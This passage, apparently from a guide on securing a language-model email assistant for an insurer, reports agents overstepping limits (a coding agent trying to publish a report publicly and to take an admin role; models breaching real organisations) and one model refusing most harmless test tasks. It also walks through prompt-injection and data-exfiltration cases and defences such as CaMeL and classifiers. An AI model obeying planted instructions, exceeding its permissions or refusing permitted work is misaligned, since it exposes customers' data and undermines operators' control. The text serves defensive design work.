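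Retrofitting worked in that the later product was far safer than the one Microsoft announced. But Microsoft had advantages that the insurer lacks. It controls the operating system, sets the hardware requirements, and could withdraw the feature before ordinary customers relied on it. One requirement at the scoping stage, that no other program may read the snapshots unless the user is present and has agreed, would have exposed the weakness in the first design. It is not known whether Microsoft ever wrote such a requirement.

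Voss reports that in March 2026, after the redesign, a new version of the tool that had exposed the original flaw could read Recall's data from another Windows process, and that Microsoft denied that this bypassed its protections. Any design for Recall has to pass the user's screen history to some program that can display it, and an attacker already on the computer can wait for that moment.

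## How can a team model threats before the system exists?

Critics found the weakness in Recall by asking what a thief with access to the computer could read. A team can ask the same kind of question about a plan while it is still easy to change. The result is a threat model, which describes what needs protecting, who might attack it, what they can reach and how they could do harm. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) repeats four questions from the security expert Adam Shostack that frame the work: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it and whether it has done enough.

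The insurer's one-sentence scope does not answer even the first of these. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, argue that a team needs a rough design before it can find realistic threats. For example, a system that keeps all its data in one place has different weaknesses from one that stores it in several places. Threat modeling therefore starts after the team has sketched a design and before anyone writes code.

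1. Draw where data will come from, which programs will handle them and where they will end up.
2. Mark every place where untrusted input enters. Also mark every place where authority changes hands, meaning that a program acts with permissions that the person behind the request does not have.
3. List what needs protecting and who might attack it.
4. Go through a fixed set of threat categories for each part of the drawing.
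5. Write down everything the team had to assume.
6. Rank the threats by how likely and how harmful they are.

### Drawing the system

Most methods start from a data flow diagram, which uses four symbols. External entities are people and systems outside the project, processes are programs that handle data, data stores hold data, and data flows are the arrows between them. Analysts often add trust boundaries, which mark where data passes between parts under different control.

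The insurer's diagram has two external entities, the person who writes the email and the company that runs the rented model. Its three processes are a mail program, a database tool and the assistant itself, meaning the ordinary software that assembles the model's input and carries out the model's requests. Its data stores are the claims database and the log. Data move between these parts in seven steps.

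1. The sender's email and attachments reach the mail program, which extracts the text and passes it to the assistant.
2. The assistant sends the developers' instructions, the email and any records to the model provider, and gets back a draft reply or a request to use a tool.
3. The assistant passes the request to the database tool, which opens the record with its own login.
4. The database tool returns the record to the assistant.
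5. The mail program sends the reply to the address that the assistant supplies.
6. The assistant saves a summary of the email in the claim file.
7. The assistant copies its input and the reply to the log.

Untrusted input enters in step 1 and again in step 4, where the claim file contains damage descriptions and garages' notes that outsiders wrote. A stranger's email may shape everything the model writes after reading it, so the team has to treat the draft reply and the saved summary as untrusted too.

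Authority passes from one party to another in steps 3, 5 and 6. In step 3, someone with no account at the insurer gets the use of the database tool's login. In step 5, the assistant writes in the insurer's name, and in step 6, a stranger's words can become part of the insurer's own records. To draw step 3 properly, the team has to ask which records that login can open, which nobody had asked before.

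The drawing can be rough. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, cite research in which written descriptions were sometimes more useful than diagrams for judging how complete a threat analysis was. For a small team, a numbered list like the insurer's may be enough.

### Assets and attackers

The insurer needs to protect its customers' policy records, the medical reports in claim files, the bank account for each payout, the right to send email in its name, and the availability of its service. Impostors and dishonest garages are the obvious attackers. It is easier to forget a customer's former partner who wants her new address, or a claims handler who is curious about a neighbour.

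Motive matters because many attacks that are possible in theory would benefit nobody. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from a software security non-profit, gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. Patients normally gain nothing by fooling it, but one who could claim compensation might paint his skin to fake the disease. An insurer using the model should therefore expect people to try. According to OWASP, the likelihood of an attack also depends on attackers' access, skill and budget, how many possible attackers there are, and the risk of getting caught.

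An assistant can do harm without any attacker. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society about what the field should work on. Threat modelling of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on came fifth among the ten priorities participants rated most cost-effective. The agenda is mainly about the most advanced systems, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that two of the companies involved sell the kind of services it recommends. But the insurer can still model a milder version of this threat, in which the assistant oversteps its task unprompted, for example by opening ten claim files to answer a question about one.

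### Six categories of threat

The best-known list of threat categories is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed in 1999, according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each violating a property the system should have.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example for the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An impostor writes from a faked address in a customer's name. |
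| Tampering | Integrity | Hidden text in an invoice changes what the assistant saves in the claim file. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can falsely deny an action) | A customer denies having asked for a new payout account, and the insurer cannot show which email led to the change. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply contains another customer's record. |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of huge attachments hold up everyone's claims. |
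| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An outsider gets the assistant to use the database tool's login on his behalf. |

Analysts apply the categories to each element of the diagram. In the version that Scandariato and colleagues describe, external entities can face spoofing and repudiation, data stores and data flows can face tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and processes can face all six. For each combination of element and category, the analyst works through a checklist of specific threats.

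The work grows quickly with the size of the system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a system with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Under this scheme, it has 166 combinations (60 + 21 + 81 + 4) before anyone considers a specific attack. Teams usually shorten the list by treating similar elements as one.

STRIDE's categories describe harms, and prompt injection is one way to cause several of them at once. An analyst who has never heard of prompt injection might correctly mark the incoming email as open to tampering but consider only that someone could alter the message in transit.

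### What STRIDE-AI adds

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) adapts the method to machine learning as STRIDE-AI. STRIDE-AI treats everything a project produces along the way as something to protect, including raw data, labels, test cases and model parameters. For each item, the team asks how it could fail, using questions from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, such as what the item must not do and how someone could misuse it.

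The list also includes project requirements. Mauri and Damiani note that requirements can fail by understating how serious an information leak would be. They know of no direct attack on a project's requirements, but they mention cases where defective requirements led to unexpected legal liability, including cases involving models for medical diagnosis.

They also redefine STRIDE's six properties for models. Authorisation, for instance, means that only authorised parties can give the model input and receive its output. The insurer's assistant breaks this rule by design because anyone may write to it, so the team has to limit what the model can access.

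Their worked example is a solar energy company that uses a model to predict equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign their measurements, which makes it hard to insert false readings. But the company adds the training labels after the signing, so an attacker with access at that point could change them without invalidating the signatures. The insurer would have a similar gap if a contractor labeled old emails "routine" or "not routine" to train its sorter.

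### Privacy threats

STRIDE covers privacy only where it overlaps with confidentiality. Researchers at KU Leuven developed LINDDUN as its privacy counterpart, and analysts can apply it to the same diagram. Its seven categories are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance.

Linking means combining pieces of data about a person, as the insurer would do if it built a health profile from someone's claims emails. Identifying means working out who is behind data that seemed anonymous, such as a masked letter about an unusual accident. Data disclosure includes sending the model provider more data than it needs to write a reply. Unawareness covers customers who do not know that a model reads their emails, or who have no way to object. Non-compliance is a breach of the law or the organisation's own policy, such as the pricing department's searches.

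Detecting is the category the insurer's team would most likely overlook. It means learning something from the mere fact that data exist. Suppose the assistant replies that there is no claim under a name when none exists, but asks for proof of identity when one does. A stranger who writes in with a neighbour's name then learns whether she has made a claim, without seeing any of her records.

Both lists cover non-repudiation, but one treats it as a protection and the other as a threat. Security engineers want proof of who did what, so a log that identifies the email requesting a new bank account protects the insurer if the sender falsely denies the request. But the same log may prove, years later, that a customer once mentioned a drinking problem. The team has to decide which facts the log must be able to prove and leave the others out.

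### Catalogues of known attacks

A team can use categories to think of possible harms and catalogues to look up attacks that someone has already carried out or demonstrated. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it). According to Mauri and Damiani, ATLAS draws on real-world observations, demonstrations by security teams and academic research.

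OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications is much shorter. It lists prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain vulnerabilities, poisoning, improper handling of the model's output, excessive agency (more power to act than the task needs), leaks of the system's hidden instructions, weaknesses in retrieval indexes, misinformation and unbounded consumption (use so heavy that the system fails or becomes very expensive). OWASP describes the list as a quick way to raise awareness and says it is intentionally incomplete.

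OWASP's longer guide contains questions that a team can answer about its own system, and the insurer's answers show how they narrow the field.

- Who trains the model? The supplier does, so the risk of poisoning lies mainly there, and the insurer has to choose a supplier it can trust and check that the model is genuine.
- Does the system put outsiders' text into the model's input? It does, so hidden instructions are a threat.
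- Can the model trigger an action that sends data to an attacker, and can it reach sensitive data? Both are true, which completes Willison's lethal trifecta.
- Will the insurer train a model on sensitive data? If it decides against this, the team can cross out membership inference and the extraction of customers' letters.

Ruling out threats is as useful as adding them. OWASP's author has often seen protections against threats that did not matter. For example, OWASP considers hidden instructions a theoretical threat that needs no treatment if data leaks are the only concern and the agent cannot send data out.

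### How much do analysts miss?

In the first two years of a study by Scandariato and colleagues, 41 master's students in computer science, working in ten teams, used STRIDE to analyze the design of a newspaper publishing system. Two experts compared the teams' reports with the threats on STRIDE's checklists that applied to the design. On average, a team found 21 valid threats, missed 39 and reported 5 that were wrong. Each valid threat took about 33 minutes to find, and a team needed about 25 working hours for the whole task, roughly half of it for writing up the results.

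In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version that already had login and permission controls, and they overlooked 69% of the threats. Results varied widely between teams. In the earlier years, one team found 53 of 55 threats and another found 8 of 60. Teams that worked longer did not find more. Discussions at the final exams suggested that students did not realise how much they had overlooked.

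Experienced analysts might do better, and the count of overlooked threats depends on which checklists the experts used. The researchers examined the two categories with the most omissions and found no particular threat that the teams kept missing. The insurer could therefore probably catch more threats by having two groups work separately and then comparing their lists.

The exercise also seems to have improved the students' requirements. Before using STRIDE, the four teams in the third year had to write down what the system needed for login and permissions. All four assumed that some kind of login existed, and none said what made a customer "authenticated". Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and a way to prove to customers that they were using the genuine service. Four teams are too few to prove much, and Scandariato and colleagues call these observations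 preliminary. Still, the insurer's team made the same mistake when it assumed that an email address was enough to identify a customer.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three newer methods, made with AI in mind, on a system much like the insurer's. A small firm uses language models to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to prepare market reports. The researchers applied the methods to the parts of the system that use AI and checked the results against OWASP's ten categories, nine of which applied.

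They identified disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning and unbounded consumption with all three methods. They identified prompt injection with ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, but not with the third method, a STRIDE-based framework for AI services. They did not identify supply chain vulnerabilities, improper handling of output, excessive agency, leaks of hidden instructions or misinformation with any of the methods.

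Those omissions would be serious for the insurer. It rents its model, so part of its risk lies with its suppliers, and its worst weakness is excessive agency, in the form of a database login that opens every record. The team can find this weakness without a special method if it marks transfers of authority. But the researchers' result comes from a single system, and they counted a category as covered only when the match was clear, so they may have understated what the methods can do.

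Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods after reading a report on the results, without having applied any of them. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software, and one member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They also asked for templates, a short training session and a connection to their ticket system. These first impressions do not show whether the team would keep using a method.

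### Letting a language model draft the threats

A team short of time may want a language model to analyze the diagram. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for this. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. Three models that can read images examine a system diagram and propose threats, and a fourth merges the proposals into one threat model.

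Bandara and colleagues trained and tested the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated records. A model that does well on these records has learned to reproduce the generator's annotations, which is weak evidence that it would find what an experienced analyst finds in a real design.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty used a language model to draft about 1,700 threats to systems in which several agents work together (*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, 2026). Some of these are easy to imagine at the insurer. In one, an approval screen shows "Update customer record" while the agent changes the production database directly, so the approver does not know what he is approving.

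One certified specialist reviewed the drafts and revised or removed the redundant and inaccurate ones. Nguyen and colleagues' description of the review does not include how many drafts failed it. They later organised the threats into 193 main items, but the drop is not an error rate because grouping also reduced the count.

They also scored 16 security frameworks against their list, and OWASP's list for agents ranked first, with 65.3% coverage. The same abstract says that no framework covers most of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the percentage.

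Neither study measures how often a model drafts a wrong threat or misses a real one. Scandariato and colleagues report both figures for students, and the insurer could collect its own for a model. The team would list threats first, ask a model for a second list, and count how many of the model's threats reviewers accept and how many of the team's threats the model missed. Making the team's list first also keeps the model's list from influencing the discussion.

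### What the team cannot know yet

At this stage the insurer has not chosen a model, so it does not know how often the model will obey hidden instructions. It can only guess how many malicious emails will arrive, and it cannot foresee what claims handlers will want the assistant to do in a year. OWASP warns that an agent with many tools can combine them in so many ways that nobody can describe all its possible behaviour in advance, and recommends monitoring and limiting the agent while it runs. Mauri and Damiani also consider it infeasible to list every failure at the first attempt, and advise teams to keep updating the analysis.

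The team can deal with such gaps by writing down its assumptions. STRIDE analysts are supposed to do this in the first step, because assumptions determine which threats apply. In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, one team assumed unlimited storage, which removed some denial-of-service threats, and another assumed that other systems shared the storage, which added disclosure threats. In practice, however, *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) reports that people tend to leave such assumptions unstated.

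A useful record includes what would follow if the assumption were false and who will check it. If the team cannot find out in time whether the assumption is true, it should choose the assumption that would do less damage if wrong. The last row of the insurer's record is an example.

| Assumption | If it is false | Who checks it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The provider deletes the insurer's data after 30 days and does not train on them. | Customers' medical details stay outside the insurer's control. | The purchasing department, before signing the contract |
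| Nobody will train a model on customers' letters. | Poisoning and the extraction of letters become threats again. | The project's owner, whenever someone proposes training |
| The model will sometimes obey hidden instructions. | The team has set stricter limits than it needed. | The testers, before launch and after every change of model |

### Ranking the threats

A team can't address every threat at once, and the threats it finds depend on when it considers risk. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two approaches in an industrial case study. Participants who began with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out attacks in more detail. Those who left risk to the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The researchers found no difference in productivity, so a team with only a day or two should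 probably start with the assets whose loss would do the most harm.

Detailed scores can give a false impression of precision. In the DREAD method, analysts rate each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and average the ratings. Mauri and Damiani used it for the solar company and scored spoofing of the training data at 4.0 and tampering with that data at 4.4. If another analyst had rated one of the five spoofing items three points higher, the order would have reversed. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and use DREAD only for a quick preliminary assessment.

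The insurer can use a coarser scale based on likelihood and impact, the two factors that OWASP recommends combining. The team rates both factors from 1 to 3, multiplies them, and puts the more harmful threat first when scores are equal. OWASP suggests keeping the result in a risk register, where each threat has an owner, a status and a planned treatment. The team may reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, accept it, or avoid it by dropping the feature that creates it.

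The ratings are judgements about an invented system. Impersonating a customer gets a 3 for likelihood because it takes no technical skill. Hidden instructions get a 2 for likelihood because surveys of public pages found few serious attacks, though an insurer's inbox is a more rewarding target. They get a 3 for harm because one email could expose any customer's record. The threat to payout accounts exists only if the assistant may change bank details, which the team has yet to settle in the scope. The assistant could reveal someone else's data in a reply without any attacker. The altered model is on the list because the team consulted OWASP's ten categories as well as STRIDE.

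| Rank | Threat | Steps in the drawing | Likelihood | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden instructions in an email or attachment make the assistant send another customer's records to a stranger. | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | Hidden instructions or an impostor's request make the assistant change the bank account for a payout. | 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | An impostor writes in a customer's name and receives details of the claim. | 1, 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
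| 4 | A reply to a genuine customer contains someone else's personal data, such as the other driver's address. | 4, 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | The log or the model provider keeps emails and medical details, and someone uses them for another purpose. | 2, 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | A stranger's instructions, saved in a claim summary, manipulate the assistant later. | 4, 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | The rented model, or the software that reads attachments, arrives with a backdoor. | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
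| 8 | A flood of large attachments delays claims and runs up the bill for the model. | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

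## Which scoping choices limit what a manipulated system can do?

The top two threats on the insurer's list both depend on a stranger manipulating the model. The team cannot predict how often that will happen, and no supplier can promise that it never will, because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. But the team can decide how much harm a manipulated model could do, and most of that decision belongs in the scope.

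The first choice is whether to use a language model at all. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after other protections, the task may not be a good use for one. Most routine emails to the insurer ask about claim status, missing documents or payment dates, which a web page behind a login could show. Nobody could persuade that page to open someone else's claim, although ordinary websites have security flaws too, and some customers would still rather write.

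If the insurer still wants a model, it has to choose how much freedom to give the model. Each row of the table describes a product an insurer could reasonably want.

| What the model may do | The worst a fooled model can do |
|---|---|
| Sort emails for claims handlers | Send an email to the wrong queue |
| Draft replies from one claim file, for a handler to send | Mislead the handler, or hide details from that file in the draft |
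| Send replies from one claim file | Send that file's contents to whoever wrote |
| Open any record, send replies and update records | Send out any customer's records, or redirect a payout |

The one-sentence scope permits even the last row.

### Two quick tests for a draft scope

The simplest test is whether a system combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers "very much a failing grade" in web security.

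The insurer cannot remove the untrusted content, since the assistant's purpose is to read customers' messages. Willison (2026) considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove. He praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules that a manipulated model cannot override.

However, designers often overlook a route by which data can leave the system. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails without approval only to the user's own inbox, but images in those emails could pass data to an outside server when the user opened the emails. Anthropic let its Claude chatbot visit only web addresses that came from the user, from a search or from a page it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher had used a site full of nested links to make Claude spell out a user's name, city and employer letter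 by letter. Anthropic has since closed that route. The insurer's assistant has a more obvious route, because it replies to whoever wrote to it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Within one session, which starts with no text left over from earlier work, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
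- C: it changes something outside itself or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant. Its owner can let it read only email from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

The tests differ mainly in property C. Suppose an email gets the insurer's assistant to change the bank account for a payout. The trifecta does not describe this attack because no data leaves the company, but the Rule of Two covers it because the assistant has changed a record. The Rule of Two is also more lenient, since it allows all three properties together under supervision.

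Both tests have gaps. They don't distinguish access to one claim file from access to a million. They also don't stop an impostor who simply asks for a customer's details, since he needs no hidden instructions. An assistant without any private data would pass both tests but could still send abusive messages in the insurer's name. Meta lists spam, agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve. A team can also wrongly treat sessions as separate when a saved claim summary carries a stranger's text into later ones.

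Agents can also cross boundaries without outside interference. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes smaller cases from the company's own use of its coding agent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A classifier blocked both actions. An agent that reads only its owner's text would pass the trifecta test but could still take either action.

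David C repeats a more precise rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then open no records, and one reading a verified customer's message could open only that customer's claim. Logins do not enforce this automatically. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there.

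### Six designs that restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger actions with effects outside the model, such as sending a message or changing a record. They compare designs for ten applications, including an email assistant and a customer service chatbot, by argument, without attack tests. They don't expect any single design to be enough for every use.

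The strictest choice is the action selector, in which the model reads a request and picks from a fixed list of actions. Ordinary software then carries out the chosen action without showing the model the result. For the insurer, the list might consist of "claim status", "missing documents", "payment date" and "pass to a claims handler". Hidden text in a record cannot affect the model, because the model never reads records, and hidden text in an email can only make it pick the wrong item. This makes the system less flexible, because developers have to foresee every request and build an action for it, and a customer whose question is not on the list gets no automatic answer.

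With plan-then-execute, the model can read untrusted data, but only after it has written a list of tool calls, and the software allows only those calls. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then write to the boss, so instructions planted in a calendar entry cannot add another recipient, though they can change what the boss receives. This approach is hard to use when the second step depends on what the first one finds.

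This design also assumes that the person making the request is honest. It would suit a claims handler who asks for help with a customer's letter, but it would do little for an assistant that takes requests directly from incoming emails, because a fraudster could then write the request that the model plans from.

Map-reduce keeps documents from affecting one another. A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers. If the insurer wanted to find all the repair invoices among a month of attachments, a malicious file could be counted as an invoice, but it could not change how the system treats any other file. The fraudster could get the same result by attaching a real invoice. The design works only when each document can be processed separately and the answers are short, so it can't summarize a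 complicated dispute.

For tasks that need longer text, Willison proposed the dual model design in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text. When the quarantined model extracts something, such as an address from an email, ordinary software stores the value under a label. The privileged model can then tell a tool to send a message to the address under that label without reading the address itself. Hidden instructions can therefore manipulate only the quarantined model, which cannot act on them.

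The quarantined model can still write text, so if it drafts a reply after reading a fraudster's email and a claim file, the fraudster can influence the draft and may get details from the file into it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this design to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since the choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. The design does add development time, because somebody has to build and test the software between the two models.

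Code-then-execute extends the same separation. The privileged model writes a complete program, which can call tools and pass text to quarantined models, and the software runs it. Unlike a simple list of calls, the program can include conditions and loops. As with plan-then-execute, an attacker can still manipulate the contents of a message.

The sixth design, context minimisation, is meant to defend against malicious users. The software deletes the user's request after the model has turned it into a database query and before the model writes its answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The request can influence which offer the chatbot looks up, but not how it words the quote. If outsiders wrote part of the query result, their text can still reach the model. The answer also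 becomes less personal, because the model no longer knows what else the customer mentioned.

### Measured results for CaMeL

The best-tested of these designs is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It is a form of code-then-execute. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL's parts fit together and extends it with static verification, which checks a program without running it. Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to tell a customer which documents are missing.

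1. A planning model reads the handler's request and a description of the tools, but no emails or records. It writes a short program that opens the claim, finds the missing documents and writes to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email or record, a quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the result, and the planning model never sees it.
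4. The interpreter labels each stored value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it compares the labels with the insurer's policies, and it can refuse to email a medical detail to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

The first three steps protect the sequence of actions, and the fourth protects the data that flow through them.

In October 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues) measured CaMeL's protection using an adapted version of AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. In the adapted version, a coordinating agent passes work to specialised ones. Each of five models faced 949 attack cases. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in every agent. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable model without CaMeL, and its attack success rate fell from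 36.1% to 0.5%.

The remaining successful attacks all worked because one agent put text from an untrusted source into its request to another, and the second agent trusted the whole request. In a separate demonstration, this was enough to send job applicants' details to an outside address, even though all three agents ran CaMeL. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass outside data separately from instructions, and had the interpreter enforce the separation, no attack succeeded. A team that plans to split the insurer's assistant into a mail agent and a database agent should therefore decide how the two agents will communicate before building either.

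The protection made the agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating data from instructions lowered it by about 3 more points. The developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before it receives any output. A scope that includes a design like this needs time for that documentation.

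These attack rates deserve some caution. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and GPT-5.5 withstood all of them without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking that result as general robustness. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL. The tests left out the policies of step 4, so they show what separating planning from reading achieves on its own.

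Attackers can also falsify the facts a plan relies on without changing the plan itself. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL, 25.0% with its separation of models, and 23.1% with its data policies as well. This limit matters most for the insurer, because a design that stops a dishonest garage from redirecting a payment may still let the garage cause the quarantined model to misreport the amount on an invoice.

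Results are weaker still for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model wrote out in advance every step and fallback that it might need. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system solved 31 of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts, though the higher figure applies only if someone can tell which attempt worked.

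Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker could steer such an agent along a branch already in its plan, for instance with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Their extra checks did not reliably stop this. Policies like those in step 4 are hard to apply here too, because the position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do. An insurer with an old claims program would be much safer building a few narrow tools with names like "get payment date" than letting an agent operate the program through the screen, because software can check what the tools do.

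*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises CaMeL and a similar Microsoft system, FIDES, for building the two-model split permanently into their architecture, which it calls a rigid design choice. That rigidity is a drawback for an all-purpose assistant, but the insurer has a short list of tasks and loses less by fixing them.

### The insurer's assistant, redesigned

The insurer does not need CaMeL for its routine emails. It can get most of the protection by using an action selector and keeping the customer's wording from influencing the reply, which is the idea behind context minimisation.

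1. The customer logs in and writes a message on the insurer's website. Ordinary software notes which customer it is.
2. The model reads the message and returns one of the four items on its list. It does not see attachments or records.
3. If the item is a question about a claim, the database tool looks up the answer for the customer who logged in. Its login can read only the claim status, the list of missing documents and the payment date.
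4. Ordinary software puts the answer into a prepared text and shows it in the customer's account.
5. Everything else goes to a claims handler, including attachments and all emails sent to the old address.

The redesign changes the threats on the insurer's list as follows.

| Threat | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| 1. A stranger receives another customer's records | Gone, as long as the login and database tool work. The model cannot choose whose claim the tool opens. |
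| 2. Someone changes the bank account for a payout | Gone from the assistant, which cannot change records. An impostor can still try a claims handler. |
| 3. An impostor receives details of a claim | Smaller. He needs the customer's login and learns only three facts. |
| 4. A reply contains someone else's personal data | Gone from automatic replies, which draw on no free text. Handlers can still make this mistake. |
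| 5. The log or the model provider keeps personal data | Smaller. The provider gets messages, which may mention an illness, but no records or attachments. |
| 6. Saved instructions manipulate the assistant later | Gone. The model never reads the claim file or writes to it. |
| 7. The model or attachment software has a backdoor | Smaller. A backdoored model can pick the wrong item, and the assistant no longer opens attachments. |
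| 8. A flood of messages delays claims | Remains, although each message costs less to process. |

The assistant can still make mistakes, such as answering a furious complaint with a payment date or sending a simple question to a busy handler. An attacker can cause the same errors, but only for his own messages.

These restrictions also make the system considerably less useful to the insurer. Garages, lawyers and customers who won't log in no longer get automatic replies. A message with two questions may get one answer. Replies express no sympathy about the accident unless the insurer adds it to the prepared text for everybody. The insurer may also miss its target of answering 70% of routine emails within five minutes. It can estimate the shortfall before development by asking two claims handlers to count how many of a month's old emails the three prepared texts would have answered.

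If the count is low, the insurer can lower the target or give the model more freedom. It might let a dual model design draft replies for claims handlers to check, with access to one claim file at a time. A fraudster could then influence a draft, so a smaller version of the first threat would return, but the draft could only contain details from the file the handler had opened. If the count is high, the team should ask again whether it needs a model. Logged-in customers could read the same three facts on the web page, and the model would be useful mainly for routing the other messages to the right handler.

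### Could better models, filters and human approval be enough?

Many companies would reject the redesign because it makes the assistant too limited. They could argue that models have become much harder to fool, that filters catch most of the remaining attacks, and that a person can approve anything risky. Willison reports that after Anthropic published test results for its coding agent in August 2026, its employee Thariq Shihipar wrote that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

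The evidence on models is encouraging, but results depend heavily on who designs the attacks. In AgentDojo-based tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, and Claude Fable 5 fell for only 1.5%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, 19% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, when it ran with full access to the computer. The tests used different tools and tasks, so they do not show that the later model is weaker. They do show that resisting every attack on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model will resist a different attacker. Resistance can also come at the expense of ordinary work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the AgentDojo-based tests, possibly because it recognised an environment designed for attacks.

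Anthropic's filter is a classifier that checks each action its coding agent proposes. Anthropic reports that, with the classifier on, none of 720 attack attempts by Trajectory Labs succeeded against three of its models. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, 72 is the better sample size, and the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios. The attackers had also tuned the scenarios against an older Claude model, not the system under test. Apollo Research did look for the classifier's weak points in separate work with Anthropic, and the classifier missed 12% of attacks before improvements and 7% afterwards. Defences that try to recognise attacks have generally failed once attackers adapted to them.

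Even a very low failure rate can be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email independently had one chance in a thousand of working, an attacker who sent a thousand would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Willison makes a related point about the 11% of dangerous actions that Anthropic's classifier let through in another test. He wants more independent confirmation of the results and doubts that any classifier could catch an instruction to install a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

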